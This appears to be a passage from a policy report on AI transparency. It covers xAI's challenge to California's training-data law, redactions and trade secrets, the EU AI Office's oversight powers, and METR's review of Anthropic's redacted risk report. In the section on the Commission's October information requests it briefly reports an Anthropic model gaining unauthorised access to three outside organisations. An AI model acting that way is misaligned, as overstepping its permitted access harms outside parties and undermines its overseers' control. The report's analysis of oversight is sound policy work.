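The two companies' figures also show how publication can mislead. Google reports 0.26 millilitres of water for a median prompt and Mistral 45 millilitres for a 400-token response, about 170 times as much. But Google counts the water that cools its data centres, while Mistral's study includes water used to manufacture servers. Elsworth and colleagues note that published estimates for similar tasks differ by a factor of ten because researchers disagree about what to count. This supports Microsoft's warning about misinterpretation,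 but the remedy is to publish the method with the figure. Both companies did so to some extent, and the Form requires it.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A court in California has had to consider whether information about training data is a trade secret. A state law, AB 2013, requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources and size of the datasets, how the company cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law exempts certain systems, such as those for national security, but unlike SB 53, has no general redaction rule. Sokhansanj (2026) calls the law "modest on its face" in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law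 (AB2013)*.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025. In January, xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. The company argued that models differ largely because of the data behind them, and that competitors who learned its sources would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. For example, many developers might train a legal model on the websites of the courts, while one that also used a less obvious source could gain an advantage. Under the US Constitution, the government must pay for private property that it takes. Since a trade secret is worth nothing once everyone knows it, xAI said, forced publication takes property without payment.

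Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown that its own were. The company had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, and it had described the industry rather than its own practices. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

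| What xAI calls secret | Why it says rivals want it | What the judge found missing | Who sees it under EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of data | They could acquire what they lack | A claim that xAI's datasets are unique | The public, for large public datasets and the most relevant domains; authorities get a fuller account |
| Amount of data | They could find gaps in their own training | A claim that xAI's datasets are unusually large or small | The public, in very wide bands; the AI Office, to two significant figures |
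| Cleaning methods | They could see which data xAI thinks works best | A claim that its methods are distinctive | Authorities and integrators, as a general description |

The ruling leaves open whether such information is valuable to rivals. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the judge as ruling on the claim "as pled", so xAI could still offer better evidence, but it would have to identify what is unusual about its data, presumably in a confidential filing. The constitutional arguments are not directly relevant to EU law. But California defines a trade secret much as the EU directive does, so a company resisting publication in Europe would probably face similar questions about what is secret and why it is valuable.

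xAI did better on free speech. It argued that the law forces it to speak and does so because of the state's views about bias in data. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal treats the summaries as commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech. The state therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the information. But he thought the law might still prove broader than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. He also rejected, for now, xAI's complaint that terms such as "dataset" were too vague, noting that the company had used the word with ease in its own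 complaint.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The stakes for other laws are considerable, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. If the judges apply the strictest free-speech test, as the company wants, companies could use the ruling against SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws too. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten them less. In July the state defended the law as an ordinary rule about information for customers, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). On 18 November xAI asked the court to reverse Bernal's decision, and ten days later the court had not published a ruling, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

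Supporters of the law argue that xAI's own experience refutes its claim of harm. In a summary of their brief to the appeals court, S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, says the company has already complied "without apparent harm to its business". But the disclosure xAI posted the day after suing was short and, by the company's own account, reveals no trade secrets, so the lack of harm does little to refute its claim. The disclosure does suggest that a company can write something under a law like AB 2013 without giving away information it values, but it is unclear whether California will accept so little.

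### How secrets leak without publication

Trade-secret lawsuits are often about people who change jobs. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to such suits against competitors and former employees. xAI sued OpenAI over information that former xAI staff had allegedly taken to OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, a judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

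An engineer who moves to a rival can bring years of experience, including knowledge of what did not work, which is more than a public document of a few pages could convey. Publication may therefore add little to what already leaks, at least between companies that hire from each other. However, lawsuits are a poor guide to how much harm publication does, because a competitor that learns from a public document has broken no law and has no reason to say where the idea came from.

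### What could help an attacker

The security argument is strongest for the model report, partly because the report must include samples of the model's answers in safety tests. If a test asks a model to plan the production of a nerve agent, a sample may contain part of a usable answer. Publishing that sample would spread dangerous information, and fixing the model afterwards would not undo that. A weakness in a filter, by contrast, stops being dangerous once the company fixes it.

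Descriptions of security measures are safer if they are general. To prove that it guards its secrets, xAI said in a public court filing that it limits access to datasets by role and time, uses security alerts and simulates break-ins. It evidently did not think this would help a thief, though more specific details might, such as the names of its storage systems or the results of the simulated break-ins.

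The Form's entry on detecting unsuitable data, such as illegal images, is the one most likely to help an attacker. Someone trying to slip harmful material into a future training set would benefit from knowing what the filters detect. But providers only have to describe their methods, and they could name the type of filter without giving its settings.

Documentation also matters less for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker can test it privately for as long as they like and will probably learn more that way than from its documents. The provider of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and block the account. A published list of weaknesses would let an attacker skip much of the trial and error that the provider might notice.

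### Redactions and omissions

A company can keep details out of a public document by cutting a passage and marking the cut, as SB 53 requires, or by writing so generally that there is nothing to cut. General wording makes omissions harder to detect. xAI took this approach in its AB 2013 disclosure, as did OpenAI when it answered the EU template by describing types of website instead of naming domains. Readers of either document cannot tell whether a detail is missing because it is a trade secret, because it is embarrassing, or because the company did not record it.

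The more a company removes in a marked redaction, the less readers can check its conclusions. Suppose the provider of the larger invented model reports that its chemical weapons filter stopped 99 per cent of requests in English and 80 per cent in Hungarian. If it removes only the word "Hungarian", readers can still see that one language is much less safe and ask when the company will fix the filter. If it removes the figures as well, they have to take the company's conclusion on trust. Anthropic came closer to the second case when it redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could accelerate other developers.

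California does not require anyone to approve redactions before publication, but auditors in Illinois (from 2028) and the AI Office in the EU can compare what a company publishes with the full text. They could use Bernal's approach and, rather than accept "trade secret" as a sufficient reason, ask the company to identify the particular information, explain how it differs from what rivals already know, and say who could use it to do harm.

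They could also ask when the reason for a redaction will expire. A repaired weakness no longer helps an attacker, and a six-month development plan is of little use to a rival two years later. California does not require companies to restore a passage once the reason for removing it no longer applies.

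## Whether authorities can check the documentation without the public

Restricted access works only if officials read the documents, understand them and act on what they find. In the EU, the AI Office is responsible for this, and it gained the power to compel providers in August 2026. The public has so far seen little of how it uses that power.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps of increasing force. The Office can demand documents and information from any provider. If the answers are not enough, it can test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model. The maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's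 parent company, Alphabet. Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding information, but Article 101 of the Act makes no such distinction. Wilson Sonsini notes that the grace period for models released before August 2025 applies to documentation as well as to training-content summaries. These powers therefore do not yet apply to many older models.

The Scientific Panel, a body of up to 60 independent experts, can alert the Office to a systemic risk, and its members can carry out evaluations. According to Mätzler, the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The main weakness is staffing. In May 2026 Christoph described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the July 2025 letter, has recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose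 models by 2030.

Authorities have a lot of documentation to read. The AI Accountability Lab's count of training-content summaries suggests that well over a hundred models are on the EU market, and many of their providers also owe technical documentation. The safety documents are fewer but much longer. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A small unit could probably read the leading developers' reports closely, but it could hardly repeat many of their tests.

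The Office can also learn from outsiders. In August it opened a complaint tool for the public, a reporting channel for integrators and a confidential one for whistleblowers. These are most useful to people who already have relevant information. An employee can disclose that a model report omits a bad test result, and an integrator can report that the documentation it received is wrong. A member of the public can't report that a company has broken a framework that nobody outside has read. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of this in California because OpenAI's framework was public.

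### Compliance dialogues and the first formal requests

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" for the Office and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The Office had already held such dialogues for a year, aiming to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks.

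This approach fits the argument that companies are more candid in private, but the Commission does not appear to have published which companies took part, what officials found wrong or what anyone changed. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the dialogue fixed any serious faults. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September the Commission also would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU.

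More is known about the formal requests of 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they prevent theft of their models
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor use of a model after its release.

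The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. She didn't name the recipients. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission must send another before it can fine the company for not answering.

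In October, Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests from the AI Office. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the report, Euronews linked the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The topics match those of the August requests, so these may be the same requests. The AI Office had apparently judged the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

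The incidents also expose a gap in the confidential system, because signatories owe no model report yet for experimental models like those behind OpenAI's agents. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. (Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so the complaint may have been about timing.)

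No fine under these powers is publicly known as of early December 2026, but four months is too short a period to conclude much from that. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later.

An authority that can read a document may still be unable to verify it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others note that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. Publishing the documents would help less, because it would not let readers inspect a data centre.

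### What outsiders learned from published frameworks

Outsiders can read some of the documentation that officials may not have time to read. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared the frameworks of five American companies with the Code's safety chapter. It also looked for frameworks from three Chinese developers.

| What the Code asks for | What the institute found in public | What it could not determine |
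|---|---|---|
| Clear responsibility for risk decisions | Anthropic and OpenAI name officers or committees; Meta refers to a leadership team | Who decides at Meta |
| An audit function | Anthropic and OpenAI provide for security audits; Meta and xAI mention none | Whether Meta or xAI has auditors anyway |
| Safe ways for staff to raise concerns | Anthropic and OpenAI describe reporting channels; Google DeepMind and Meta mention none | Whether other company policies protect staff |
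| A safety framework | None from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud | Whether they have unpublished ones |

An official could settle most of the gaps in the last column with a single question. A gap in a public framework is a reason to ask, but it does not prove that the company has done anything wrong, and two of the five frameworks are older than the final Code. The comparison is still useful to people who cannot question a company. An investor or a member of parliament can see from it that xAI's framework identifies no body to oversee its risk management.

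Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure in the third draft of the EU's GPAI Code of Practice. Their report, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, found such passages from at least five companies for most measures. This weakens the complaint that the drafters were asking for things unknown in the industry. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell from public text whether companies had done what they promised, and they do not present the matches as evidence of legal compliance.

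Public promises let outsiders notice when a document is late, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is much harder for them to tell whether a published document describes the model accurately.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's August risk report is a rare test of whether authorities can check documentation without the public, because METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, read both a private version and the public one.

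The security blogger learned from the public version that Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. But the two versions differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

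The number matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but readers could not tell from it that Anthropic itself thought the figure might be above two.

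METR also estimated how quickly Anthropic's models had improved, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so someone with only these figures could conclude that the pace had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

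Most of the team settled on about two, relying partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing. Readers can therefore partly check the first condition of the threshold but have little evidence for checking the second. Cotra concluded from the public text that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

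Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but repeated the company's argument that the redacted details could speed up other labs. This is a stronger reason than an ordinary trade-secret claim, because faster progress elsewhere is part of the danger METR was assessing. It justifies withholding the details from the public, but hardly from a government. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the US Congress subpoena them. The AI Office could also ask for them, though it is unclear whether it has.

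The episode offers support to both sides of the debate. Readers of the public report could not have found the problem by reading more carefully, but METR, an independent evaluator with access, corrected the record within three months. That supports those who think access matters more than publication. However, METR could do this only because Anthropic had made a public statement and let METR publish its findings. An official who noticed the same discrepancy in a confidential file might have raised it with Anthropic but, because of Article 78, with few others.

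### How far METR depends on Anthropic

METR's access has varied by project. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under stricter terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* than the METR staff who studied acceleration. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that a newer arrangement gives six METR staff much wider access and gives Anthropic no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

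| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could use | What Anthropic could block | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk, October 2026 | The internal risk report | The whole review or any part of it | Nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Any non-public information | Most of the best evidence |
| Arrangement announced in October 2026 | Nearly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Not METR's risk analysis | Too early to tell |

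All of this access depends on Anthropic's consent. Midway through the assessment of acceleration, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, and one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, also raises questions about the independence of the newer arrangement.

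METR (2026) nevertheless criticised Anthropic's previous risk report in May, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

At the top of each report, METR states whether the company made redactions and whether they affected the findings, a practice that would be easy to copy. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redactions affected the conclusions except where noted. California requires companies to justify their redactions, but a statement from an independent reader would be worth more than the company's justification.

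### Auditors, vetted researchers and official summaries

A legal right of access would make outside readers less dependent on companies' goodwill. Illinois will give auditors this right from 2028, and an auditor who read both versions of the August report could have noticed what METR did. If a public body accredited auditors, it would test their competence, and the threat of losing a licence might discourage them from being lenient with the clients who pay them. Experts would still be scarce. METR already provides technical assistance to the AI Office, so the same few specialists could end up both advising the regulator and examining the companies.

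Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which the ODI has cited as a precedent, a national regulator, rather than the company, decides which researchers can get data from a very large online platform. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure, and need it for research on systemic risks. If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a request. The platform can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but must then propose another way to provide the data. Researchers must make their results available to the public free of charge.

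With vetted access for AI, a linguist who suspected that safety filters fail in smaller languages could ask for the test results by language, warn the companies and publish after they had fixed the filters. Unlike Illinois's auditors, the linguist could choose the question. The procedure would be too slow for urgent warnings and seems excessive for the technical documentation of ordinary models, where rounded public figures would often be enough. The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40, so vetted access would need an amendment or a new commitment in the Code.

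The AI Office could also write public summaries itself. The European Medicines Agency does this for medicines, publishing its own assessment reports with commercially confidential information removed. A company's engineers could still write frankly, because their own words would not be published. In Anthropic's case, the Office would only have needed to write that the company's estimate was close to its threshold and might exceed it, which would have given a rival nothing to copy. The drawback is that the Office would be reporting on its own supervision, and it has not yet published the results of any dialogue. It could start with less sensitive facts, such as how many dialogues it has held, what they covered, and how many led a company to change something.

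The public has even less information about the federal arrangement in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government has shown that it can force a company to withdraw a model, but outsiders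 have little way to judge how well it tests models or whether it had good reason to act.
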